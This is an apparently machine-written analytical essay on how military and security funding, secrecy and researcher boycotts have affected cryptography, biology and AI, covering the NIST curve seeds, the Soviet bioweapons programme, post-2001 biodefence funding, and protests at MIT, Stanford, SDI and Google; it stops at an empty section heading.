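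Rogaway also examined the funding of papers at Crypto, a leading conference. Among those that acknowledged American funding from outside the authors' own institutions, fewer than 15% named the Defense Department between 2000 and 2010, compared with 65% from 2012 to 2015. He urged colleagues to think hard before taking military money, which he believed had influenced their values and their choice of problems. The figures show that military funding became more common among these papers, but not that it changed which problems researchers chose.

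James Comey, the FBI's director at the time, argued instead that strong encryption was already stopping the police from reading criminals' messages even when a judge had approved it. Rogaway thought this framing was misleading because governments had far more information about people than ever before. Both points can be true, since a police force may have more data in total and still be unable to read a particular message it needs.

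Cryptographers have other possible answers. Members of their international association passed a resolution against mass surveillance in 2014, so they had not been entirely silent. It is also hard to predict which theory will be useful. The number theory behind RSA seemed to have no practical use for centuries. Military money has sometimes paid for privacy too, as when the US Naval Research Laboratory developed onion routing, the method Tor uses to hide what people do online. Tor is a good reason to doubt that military funding always serves surveillance, but it doesn't answer Rogaway's complaint that most of his colleagues were working on something else.

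### The suspicious seeds that turned out to be timestamps

The Snowden disclosures also made people more suspicious of other NSA work, including the elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000, which protect a large share of internet connections. The designers generated each curve by putting a starting number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the seeds without justifying them. In theory, the agency could have tried huge numbers of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

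The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. Amateurs tried for years to guess the phrase. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had worked out how the seeds were really made in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the computer's clock time. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, that time was 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

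Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software and had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains why a backdoor is now implausible. Two cryptographers, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, had described a way to plant one that required a choice of about 2⁷⁰ seeds. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 combined. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options, roughly a trillion times too few.

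Suppose the agency knew of a weakness that affects one curve in a trillion. With a billion options, its chance of finding such a curve would have been about 0.1%. If the weakness affected one curve in a million, the agency could easily have found a weak curve, but open researchers have studied these curves for over 25 years and would have been much more likely to notice such a common weakness.

The same procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda's estimate already allows for this.

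The NSA could have prevented these doubts by recording a few timestamps in 1997. The doubts did some harm, though it is hard to measure. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group, which received the bounty, wrote that they had gradually weakened trust (Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*). Valsorda thinks that specialists were never seriously worried and that the suspicion appealed mainly to the wider public. If he is right, the doubts did much less harm to research than Dual EC did.

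### The unpublished discoveries of 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the owners of classified and military networks to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by a quantum computer. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the faster move.

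The warning concerned a separate discovery from the one Anthropic had published two days before, although many people assumed they were the same. Anthropic's was a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, told journalists that the discovery behind the warning was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark". According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the centre had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

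Outsiders immediately began to guess at the reason for the NSA's advisory. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the algorithms the NSA had told operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had preferred larger keys in earlier guidance and would have listed the same algorithms without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that none of the listed algorithms had been approved for the operators' networks in the first place.

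Hurst's objection is a good one, but Schneier offers some support for Valsorda. He added to his blog post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean merely that an attack is faster than it should be. If Valsorda is right, the NSA did not plant the weakness, because his list includes Curve25519, a popular curve that Bernstein designed without the agency. The finding about the seeds made a deliberate backdoor implausible, but it did not rule out a new attack on all curves of their size.

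The officials have a reasonable case for withholding the details. Researchers who find a flaw in software usually give its makers time to fix it before publishing, and replacing the encryption in old equipment can take years. But the announcement is also an attention hazard, because anyone with a capable AI model now knows there is something to find in the cryptography people use today and has a list of places to start looking. Open researchers took 16 years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis when they didn't know it existed, but someone could rediscover what the officials are withholding much sooner.

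The people best able to explain the problem are mostly quiet. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) acknowledges that they have promised to keep the details secret and could lose access to the most important development of their careers if they speak. He worries that organisations will respond to rumours with rushed, expensive upgrades. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was using them, a question no one without a clearance can answer.

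Private companies made this discovery and took it to the government, whereas in the 1970s the agencies made the discoveries and universities repeated them. Officials cannot normally classify a discovery made by private companies, so the silence may be due to agreements and the companies' own caution as much as to the law. The public statements don't show which of these reasons applies, or how long the details will stay secret.

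## What did secret biological weapons and biodefence programmes do to biology and its norms?

Most states have agreed to ban biological weapons, and a government that secretly develops them violates a norm it claims to support. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, broke no treaty by keeping their cryptography secret. American biology after 2001 also shows what happens when a government suddenly spends heavily on open research for security reasons.

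### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), no other treaty banned a whole class of weapons of mass destruction until the Chemical Weapons Convention more than 20 years later.

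The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, making, keeping or transferring biological weapons, but allows them to study dangerous germs to protect people from them. Defensive and offensive research can look much the same, so whether a laboratory's work is legal may depend on its government's intent.

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. Its Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, just as the country was agreeing to the ban on biological weapons. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and tens of thousands of people. Most countries' programmes have had fewer than 100 people, according to *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025). Soviet officials hid much of the work in civilian ministries and in Biopreparat, which posed as a pharmaceutical organisation. The West discovered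 the programme's full size when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

### How Ovchinnikov sold molecular biology

Until 1964 Lysenko's influence kept genetics out of Soviet teaching and most research. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hid geneticists among their staff, and the Institute of Molecular Genetics grew out of Kurchatov's atomic energy institute. But according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), most Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s still did not understand molecular biology, the study of how genes and proteins work.

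Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist, did understand it, and he was also a skilled politician. He joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Zilinskas argues that Ovchinnikov saw how far Soviet biology had fallen behind and concluded that only a military argument would bring in enough money to catch up. He could tell the generals that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering to make weapons, so the Soviet Union had to learn it too.

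Ovchinnikov supposedly summed up his tactics by saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure he said it. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed former weapons scientists for their history of the programme, published in 2012. Nearly all the scientists considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person in winning political and military support for the programme. Several thought he had little interest in weapons and wanted power, and money to give to scientists he favoured.

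The most specific evidence is a memorandum that Ovchinnikov reportedly sent to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. Vladimir Pasechnik, the scientist who defected in 1989, described it but had never read it, having only heard about it from friends in the Academy. They told him that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's 1938 memorandum urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. That date is probably wrong, because Hahn and Strassmann did not discover fission until December 1938.

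Ovchinnikov also needed a military ally and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who helped to direct the later programme, recalls in his memoir that in the late 1960s Smirnov had critics inside the defence ministry who thought biological weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov a new argument against them. The General Staff also liked to copy American military technology. Ovchinnikov may have been essential, but many of the generals were inclined to accept what he proposed.

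Historians can be fairly confident that Ovchinnikov promoted the programme, but much less confident about how the decision was made. The Russian government still keeps all the documents from that time secret, and the scientists who talked lacked the clearance to know what the leaders discussed. Ludgate (2012), reviewing the 2012 history in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, notes that earlier accounts relied on very few primary sources, many of them flawed. Accounts also differ on dates. Zilinskas puts the secret order that set up Biopreparat in 1971, while a recent director of Ovchinnikov's old institute listed government decrees from 1973, 1981 and 1985. The director described the work as "biosecurity", but agreed that Ovchinnikov had persuaded the leadership to fund it.

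### What civilian biology gained and lost

Civilian biology gained most clearly from a second government order, issued in 1974, to develop biotechnology for medicine, agriculture and industry. According to Zilinskas, the order allowed biotechnology the military had decided to acquire to spread to civilian institutes doing unclassified research. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences, including Ovchinnikov's own, became main contractors for the secret programme and received generous funding. The encyclopedia article *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)* mentions a reported $300 million in 1984 for new buildings at his institute, but it is a weak source for such a large figure. There seems to be no reliable total for what civilian biology received.

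The programme also created jobs for scientists. According to The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik was studying biological uses of polymers at a Leningrad institute in 1974 when the defence ministry offered him his own biotechnology laboratory. Other obituaries say he could spend almost without limit on staff and Western equipment. A Soviet scientist who stayed in open research could hardly expect a laboratory of his own or a budget like that.

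Open biology lost people like Pasechnik to the programme, and some were eminent. Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist who had helped to start the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, chaired the secret council that designed the programme. Domaradskij was the council's deputy head. *Return to Obolensk*, a book excerpt on the website of the bookseller Powell's, describes how he confirmed to his co-author, Wendy Orent, that the chairman was the same Zhdanov.

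Scientists in the programme still published. Zilinskas found that staff of the Soviet anti-plague institutes could publish some of their work, including studies that would count as defensive, but never stated its defensive purpose. Foreign readers could use these results without knowing why the research had been done. They could not see the unpublished work, and nobody outside the programme knows how much of it would have been useful in medicine.

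It is also hard to say how much the military contributed to the growth of Soviet molecular biology. Lysenko had already fallen from power, so geneticists no longer needed the kind of protection that Soviet physicists and cyberneticists had needed. Some were responding directly to foreign science. Aleksandr Baev, who helped found the first Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of microorganisms in 1972, recalled that a 1969 American paper in *Nature* had caught his attention, along with news that Congress had given geneticists $10 million. Soviet biology would probably have taken up the new methods without the military, but more slowly and with less money.

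The army may have got less than Ovchinnikov promised. According to Leitenberg, Soviet stockpiles in 1990 still contained only genetically unmodified germs. He adds that American and European aid later helped convert the Biopreparat facilities to civilian research and business, so open science gained some of the laboratories. The three main military institutes remained closed to outsiders.

### Did Moscow believe in a hidden American programme?

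Soviet leaders had some reason to doubt that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army deliberately created an attention hazard by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969, they sent messages through a double agent claiming that the United States was secretly continuing the programme. The White House and the CIA learned of these messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

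In their history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas treat this as a serious mistake. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their view that it may have led to a large expansion of one part of the Soviet programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives a more cautious summary of their argument, in which the operation may have strengthened an existing belief that gave the programme "impetus, if not legitimacy".

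Two years after the book came out, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty. He based this on interviews with officials and senior scientists. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 do not mention the deception, but they were written at least 15 years after the decision. Both views could be right, since false reports may have influenced what the programme produced without being the reason it existed.

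The belief in an American programme was useful even if Soviet leaders did not share it. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the Americans were doing the same work. Some found the briefings crude, but those who believed them found it easier to take part in research they might otherwise have refused.

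Openness did not end suspicion about the American biological weapons programme. The Americans let journalists watch them destroy the weapons, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited a former weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre. The delegation's leader complained that the visit had been superficial. A suspicious visitor could always suppose that the work had moved to a university or a company.

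### The secret American projects of 2001

On September 4, 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, but had made only harmless organisms there. Military intelligence also planned to recreate a modified germ that Russian scientists had described, to test an American vaccine against it.

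Officials called all three projects defensive, and no evidence has emerged that the United States meant to use the results as weapons. The bomb was the hardest to justify legally. The convention allows states to keep germs for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons and delivery equipment contains no such exception. American officials argued that a model bomb built for a defensive test was not "designed" for hostile use. Some of their colleagues had reportedly disagreed.

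Secrecy did more damage here than the research might have done. The United States had not listed the projects in the annual declarations that treaty members exchange to reassure each other, and in July 2001 it rejected a plan for inspections. Foreign governments therefore saw a country that hid work close to the legal limit and opposed a way of checking it. Russian officials now maintain that the Soviet programme was purely defensive too, and the United States is in a weaker position to demand proof because it kept its own defensive work secret.

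### Is it the norm or the weapon's uselessness that restrains states?

The Soviet programme shows that the ban could not stop a determined government. It is less clear whether hiding the programme shows that the ban had some force. There may have been other reasons for hiding it, since the Soviet Union kept most military research secret and a secret weapon has the advantage of surprise. But according to Zilinskas, the Soviet Union classified the biological programme even more highly than its nuclear weapons because the programme was about to become illegal. Secrecy also meant giving up any chance of deterring enemies by announcing the weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders. These signs suggest that exposure would have damaged the Soviet Union, though not enough to make its leadership stop.

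The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention probably did more harm to trust than to the ban. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the secret weapons programme had existed, and Russia agreed that year to let the Americans and British visit its military laboratories. Negotiations over the visits had broken down by 1996. No country is known to have left the treaty or started a weapons programme in response to the violation.

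Cross and Carus think that states mostly abstain because the weapons are of little military use. They count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, and one that used the weapons on a large scale, Japan in China during the Second World War. France, Britain and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones. The number of programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the convention had come into force. In 2025 the American government named only two countries with offensive programmes, Russia and North Korea, although it had concerns about Iran and China. Cross and Carus say that some people think the norm has weakened recently, but that the number of programmes has not risen.

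Cross and Carus are arguing against scholars such as Michelle Bentley, whose book *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2024) gives much more weight to the belief that biological weapons are uniquely unacceptable. They agree that the norm matters, and even treat states' desire to hide their programmes as evidence of it. But they disagree about which cause comes first, because they think governments readily sign treaties giving up weapons they don't want.

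The norm affects how useful the weapons are, which is a difficulty for Cross and Carus. They point out that a biological arsenal can't deter anyone unless its owner announces it, and that no government can announce one while nearly every state has joined the convention. Without the ban, the weapons would therefore have had at least one more use, as a deterrent. But the history of the 1970s gives Bentley little support, because a strong taboo should have reduced the number of programmes sooner.

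The counts are also uncertain. Western intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme, the largest in history, and a small programme would be much easier to hide. If several states have undiscovered programmes, there is less restraint for either explanation to account for.

Cross and Carus also found that scientific advisers were decisive in starting several programmes, including those of Britain, Japan and the United States, though the advisers often had only vague ideas about military use. Ovchinnikov seems to fit that pattern. A norm among scientists could therefore matter even where generals are indifferent, because it might discourage the people most likely to propose such weapons.

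### The money that followed the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Congress responded by greatly increasing funding for biodefence research. Most of the money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a civilian funder whose researchers normally publish their work. NIAID's biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to about $1.66 billion in 2005.

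In March 2005, 758 microbiologists signed Altman, Bassler and colleagues' *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They argued that the focus on possible weapons was leaving basic research on bacteria and research on more common diseases short of money. The signers calculated that grants for research on germs outside biodefence had fallen by 27%, according to Down To Earth's *Obsessive compulsive funding*. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who helped to organise the letter, told Miller, in *Scientists*, that the next breakthroughs would be less likely to come from Americans. Miller also reported that another 77 scientists, who worked at NIH, soon joined the criticism. A *Washington Post* editorial accused the signers of failing to understand the threat, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health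 and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005) recounts.

NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) disputed the calculation. The signers had counted grants approved by four review panels, but by 2004 thirty panels were reviewing grants on the physiology of bacteria. They had also compared a period of five years with one of four years and four months. If the number of grants per year had not changed, the shorter period would still have had 13% fewer, so adjusting for its length reduces the fall from 27% to about 16%.

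NIAID mainly argued that the biodefence money was new. Its non-biodefence budget grew 52%, from $1,744 million in 2000 to $2,646 million in 2005. Anthony Fauci, its director, said that if NIAID had not taken the biodefence money, other departments would have spent it without involving NIH scientists (California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*). If he was right, the money did not crowd out other government spending on microbiology.

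But these totals don't fully answer the complaint. NIAID also pays for research on AIDS and the immune system, so its general budget could grow while basic bacteriology shrank. NIAID showed that grants on bacterial physiology had increased, but that count included biodefence grants. It had also moved some existing studies of dangerous germs into the biodefence budget. This made biodefence funding appear to grow faster than it did, and freed general funds for other microbiology.

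NIAID acknowledged a small decline in its research grants outside biodefence, from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, or about 6%. Biodefence grants rose from 491 to 887 over the same period. NIAID blamed the decline on rising costs and a flat budget. When asked whether researchers were leaving other subjects for biodefence, it replied that those who moved would still be contributing to knowledge of infectious diseases. That is a reasonable answer, but it comes close to an admission that the money had changed what researchers worked on.

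### What the new rules cost

The government also tightened its rules for certain dangerous germs and toxins, which it calls select agents. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories that possessed any to register and their staff to pass a security check. The rules barred some people from handling select agents, including most citizens of countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism. The rules did not make research results secret.

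M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the effect of these laws from published papers. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover, as a control. They counted papers, authors and collaborations between institutions, matched the papers to research funding, and interviewed some of the researchers by telephone. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers per million dollars, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

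| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, the control, so the rules can't explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If their costs would otherwise have risen by the same factor as the control's, the additional increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

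Overall, research on both anthrax and Ebola grew. Researchers published more papers, more institutions took part and new people entered the field, although many did not stay. Americans worked with foreign researchers more often on Ebola, but less often on anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. This decline was surprising because the rules should have affected that research least.

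The researchers themselves were sure that the rules slowed them down. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some said the paperwork doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, had waited nine months for a virus sample from Germany. When she arrived in 1998, she needed about a month to get into the most secure laboratory, but by 2010 new staff needed six to nine months before they could even begin training. Her experience may have been worse than average because the Army had added its own rules. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers working with select agents said they had spent research money on security. Most did not oppose regulation itself, and in a later survey 93% thought the government should regulate these germs.

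The sudden increase in money may also have reduced the number of papers per dollar. NIAID wanted vaccines and drugs, which are expensive to develop and produce few papers. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped design the original rules in the 1990s, adds that the study did not account for the rising cost of laboratory animals or secure laboratory work. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants.

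The same laws covered anthrax and Ebola, yet the cost of a paper rose much more for anthrax, which had just killed five people and was a priority for the new funding. This suggests that the funding contributed to the increase. But Ebola researchers already worked under the strictest safety precautions, so the new rules may have added less to their costs. A better test would use germs that the rules cover but that attracted little biodefence money. The government's list includes several crop diseases, and if papers on those also became much more expensive after 2002, the rules would be the more likely cause.

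## Do researchers' refusals to do military work change anything?

The microbiologists who protested in 2005 disliked how the government divided its money but were not refusing to do biodefence research. Other scientists have refused military work outright or tried to remove it from their campus or company. They have often changed who did the work and where, but have seldom stopped it.

Military work also changes the institutions that do it. People there may come to see it as normal or rebel against it, and both have happened at MIT and Google.

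### How MIT gave up its missile laboratory

In the 1960s MIT ran two large laboratories for the military. Lincoln Laboratory specialised in radar and air defence. The Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. Together they accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in the 1969 fiscal year, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. Radical students wanted the university to give up all research aimed at killing people. Moderates complained about the secrecy and said the talent could have gone into problems like housing and pollution.

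On March 4, 1969, students and faculty held a one-day research strike called for by about 50 senior professors. The faculty organisers persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection on science and society. A book review on the history site Bunk describes the talks as the most palatable protest the organisers could think of.

*Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998) gives the laboratory's account of what followed. The activists concentrated on Poseidon, a submarine missile with several warheads, which they expected to speed up the arms race. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused to halt weapons research but asked a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff to review it. The panel wanted to keep both laboratories, with less secrecy and a better balance of research. MIT's governing body then decided that the university should not take on new work designing weapons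 for operational use but could still develop technology with defence applications.

Draper left his post as director that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) reported his view that defence research was vital and that civilian projects should not replace it. Radicals also disliked the new policy. An article preserved on the website Science and Revolution called it a "phony conversion" because the laboratories could do everything short of the final development of a weapon. In November a few hundred demonstrators tried to block the Instrumentation Laboratory's entrances, but police had cleared the street by 9:45 a.m.

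For a year a committee checked every proposal from the two laboratories against the new policy. It held up the Instrumentation Laboratory's bid to design the guidance system for Trident I, the Navy's next submarine missile. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln's work complied with the policy and that the work of the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, did not. MIT would keep Lincoln and give up the Draper laboratory, which became an independent non-profit on July 1, 1973.

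The missile work continued after the Draper Laboratory separated from MIT, and the government transferred all its contracts to the new organisation. The Navy had put the laboratory in charge of Trident's guidance system in 1971, while it was still a division of MIT, and deployed the missile in 1979. According to Morgan and colleagues, independence helped the laboratory because it could make decisions without the university and charge a fee on its contracts. It moved into a new building near the campus. By 1980 nuclear guidance dominated its work, a third of its directors had ties to MIT, and more than 300 MIT students had been involved with it the year before (figures from the laboratory's annual report, cited by Wiltshire in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*).

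Many of the student activists had wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and turn it to peaceful work. Once the laboratory was independent, they had no say in what it did.

### Stanford's ban on secret research

Stanford went further than MIT, as Leslie (1993) recounts in *The Cold War and American Science*. In April 1969 students occupied its Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days, and about 8,000 people came to an outdoor meeting to debate classified research. On April 24 the faculty senate adopted rules that effectively banned such research from campus.

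At the time, Stanford's electronics laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts that broke the new rules. One of the laboratories closed, and 25 of its staff moved to the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), taking $800,000 in contracts, roughly 40% of the banned total. Six others started their own businesses. It is unclear what happened to the remaining contracts. Stanford owned SRI, which did more military work than the university, and the protesters wanted to restrict that work too. The trustees instead decided to let SRI buy its independence, with no restrictions on its research. Soon afterwards, SRI took on the CIA's research on remote viewing.

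Frederick Terman, the engineer who had built up Stanford's defence research, argued that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to do classified work. He also pointed out that Harvard banned such work but let its professors get round the ban by consulting or working with MIT.

The campus protests had one lasting effect on open research. Universities moved much of their secret work to separate sites, so fewer students would write classified theses. When the Pentagon tried to recruit academics again in the 1980s, officials promised that any classified work would be done in industry or off campus.

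### The physicists' pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a partly space-based defence against nuclear missiles, officially named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and called Star Wars by critics. In May 1985 two young physicists at Cornell University, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, started a campaign against accepting SDI money, according to Physics Today. Their campaign merged with a similar one at the University of Illinois.

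Signers promised neither to seek nor to accept SDI funds. They thought the system would not work and would make war more likely. They also wanted to keep respected scientists from legitimising the programme. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), they argued that researchers who took part would lend their university's name to the programme and "give legitimacy" to it while it was seeking support in Congress.

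By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that the signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. John Kogut of Illinois, one of the organisers, later counted 21 Nobel laureates among them (Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*). Some computer scientists also took a stand, including eight at Berkeley who signed Thompson, Lawler and colleagues' *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

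Despite the boycott, many people applied for Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) funding. Academics had sent in close to 2,000 applications by August 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. In the first months of 1986, the SDI office received another 3,000 unsolicited proposals and could fund only 10% of them. At that rate, the office could still have awarded every grant if nine out of ten applicants had joined the boycott.

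The boycott may still have lowered the quality of the applicants, because so many people in the best departments signed it. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, replied that the vast majority of signers worked in fields it didn't need. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may have been partly right, since a laser programme loses little when a particle theorist refuses to work on lasers.

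The pledge also went further than many physicists wanted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had grown out of the March 4 protest at MIT, paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that respondents opposed deploying the system by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. The second result is more believable because the Union was campaigning against SDI.

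Staff at government and industrial laboratories circulated a letter to Congress instead of a pledge to refuse SDI money. Professors could turn the money down and keep their jobs, but laboratory staff had little control over the source of their funding, so signing a pledge could have meant promising to resign.

Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had once run DARPA, shared the signers' worries about SDI but opposed the boycott. Academics judge each other's papers and grant applications, and he thought they would judge less fairly if they also pressed each other on whose money to take (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*). Researchers also faced pressure from the Defense Department. Donald Hicks, an under secretary there, told senators he was not keen to fund people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

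Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*, that he hoped to slow the programme enough for Congress to think again. Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for, but SDI's budget still rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993 and put more emphasis on defence against shorter-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and several of the technologies had disappointed their supporters, so it is hard to give the pledge much credit.

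The SDI boycott probably did more as a public statement. APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that physicists who only wanted to turn down the money could have done so silently. By signing together, the boycotters made it difficult for officials to claim that scientists were united behind SDI. Readers could still take a signature as either a technical or a political judgement, and Slayton (2007), in *Discursive Choices*, describes how the boycotters moved between the two.

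### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven with software that picked out objects in drone footage, under a contract reportedly worth about $9 million at first. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

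The promise had some effect. That October Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. Maven kept growing without Google because Palantir and other companies took over the work.

Some people in the industry thought Google had behaved badly. Jeff Bezos, who then ran Amazon, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

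Researchers outside a project can also threaten to boycott the people running it. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened what newspapers called an AI weapons laboratory with the defence company Hanwha Systems. In April Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, and more than 50 colleagues from around the world announced that they would stop visiting KAIST or working with anyone there. KAIST's president promptly promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and Walsh called off the boycott within days. The laboratory stayed open, and KAIST said it had never meant to build such weapons, so the boycotters may have won a promise without changing the research. They also had no way to check whether KAIST kept its promise.

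Google removed its own promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote the blog post explaining the new principles. The post cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. In April 2026 Google signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". About 600 employees had reportedly opposed it (Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*).

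Google's employees won in 2018 but lost in 2026 because the company had more at stake the second time. Maven was a tiny contract, but by 2026 the Pentagon was buying from all of Google's main rivals and had just shown, in its dispute with Anthropic, how it might treat a company that refused. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the employees' leverage now looked limited.

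The protest was also smaller. The 4,000 people who signed in 2018 were nearly 5% of a workforce of about 85,000, while the 600 in the later protest were about 0.3% of the roughly 190,000 people who now work for Google's parent company. But that comparison exaggerates the decline, because the AI staff protested more than the rest. Within a day or two, Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, collected about 250 signatures for an internal petition from two research divisions with several thousand employees in total. Employees also had more reason to keep quiet, because Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over its work for the Israeli government.

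### The resignations of 2026

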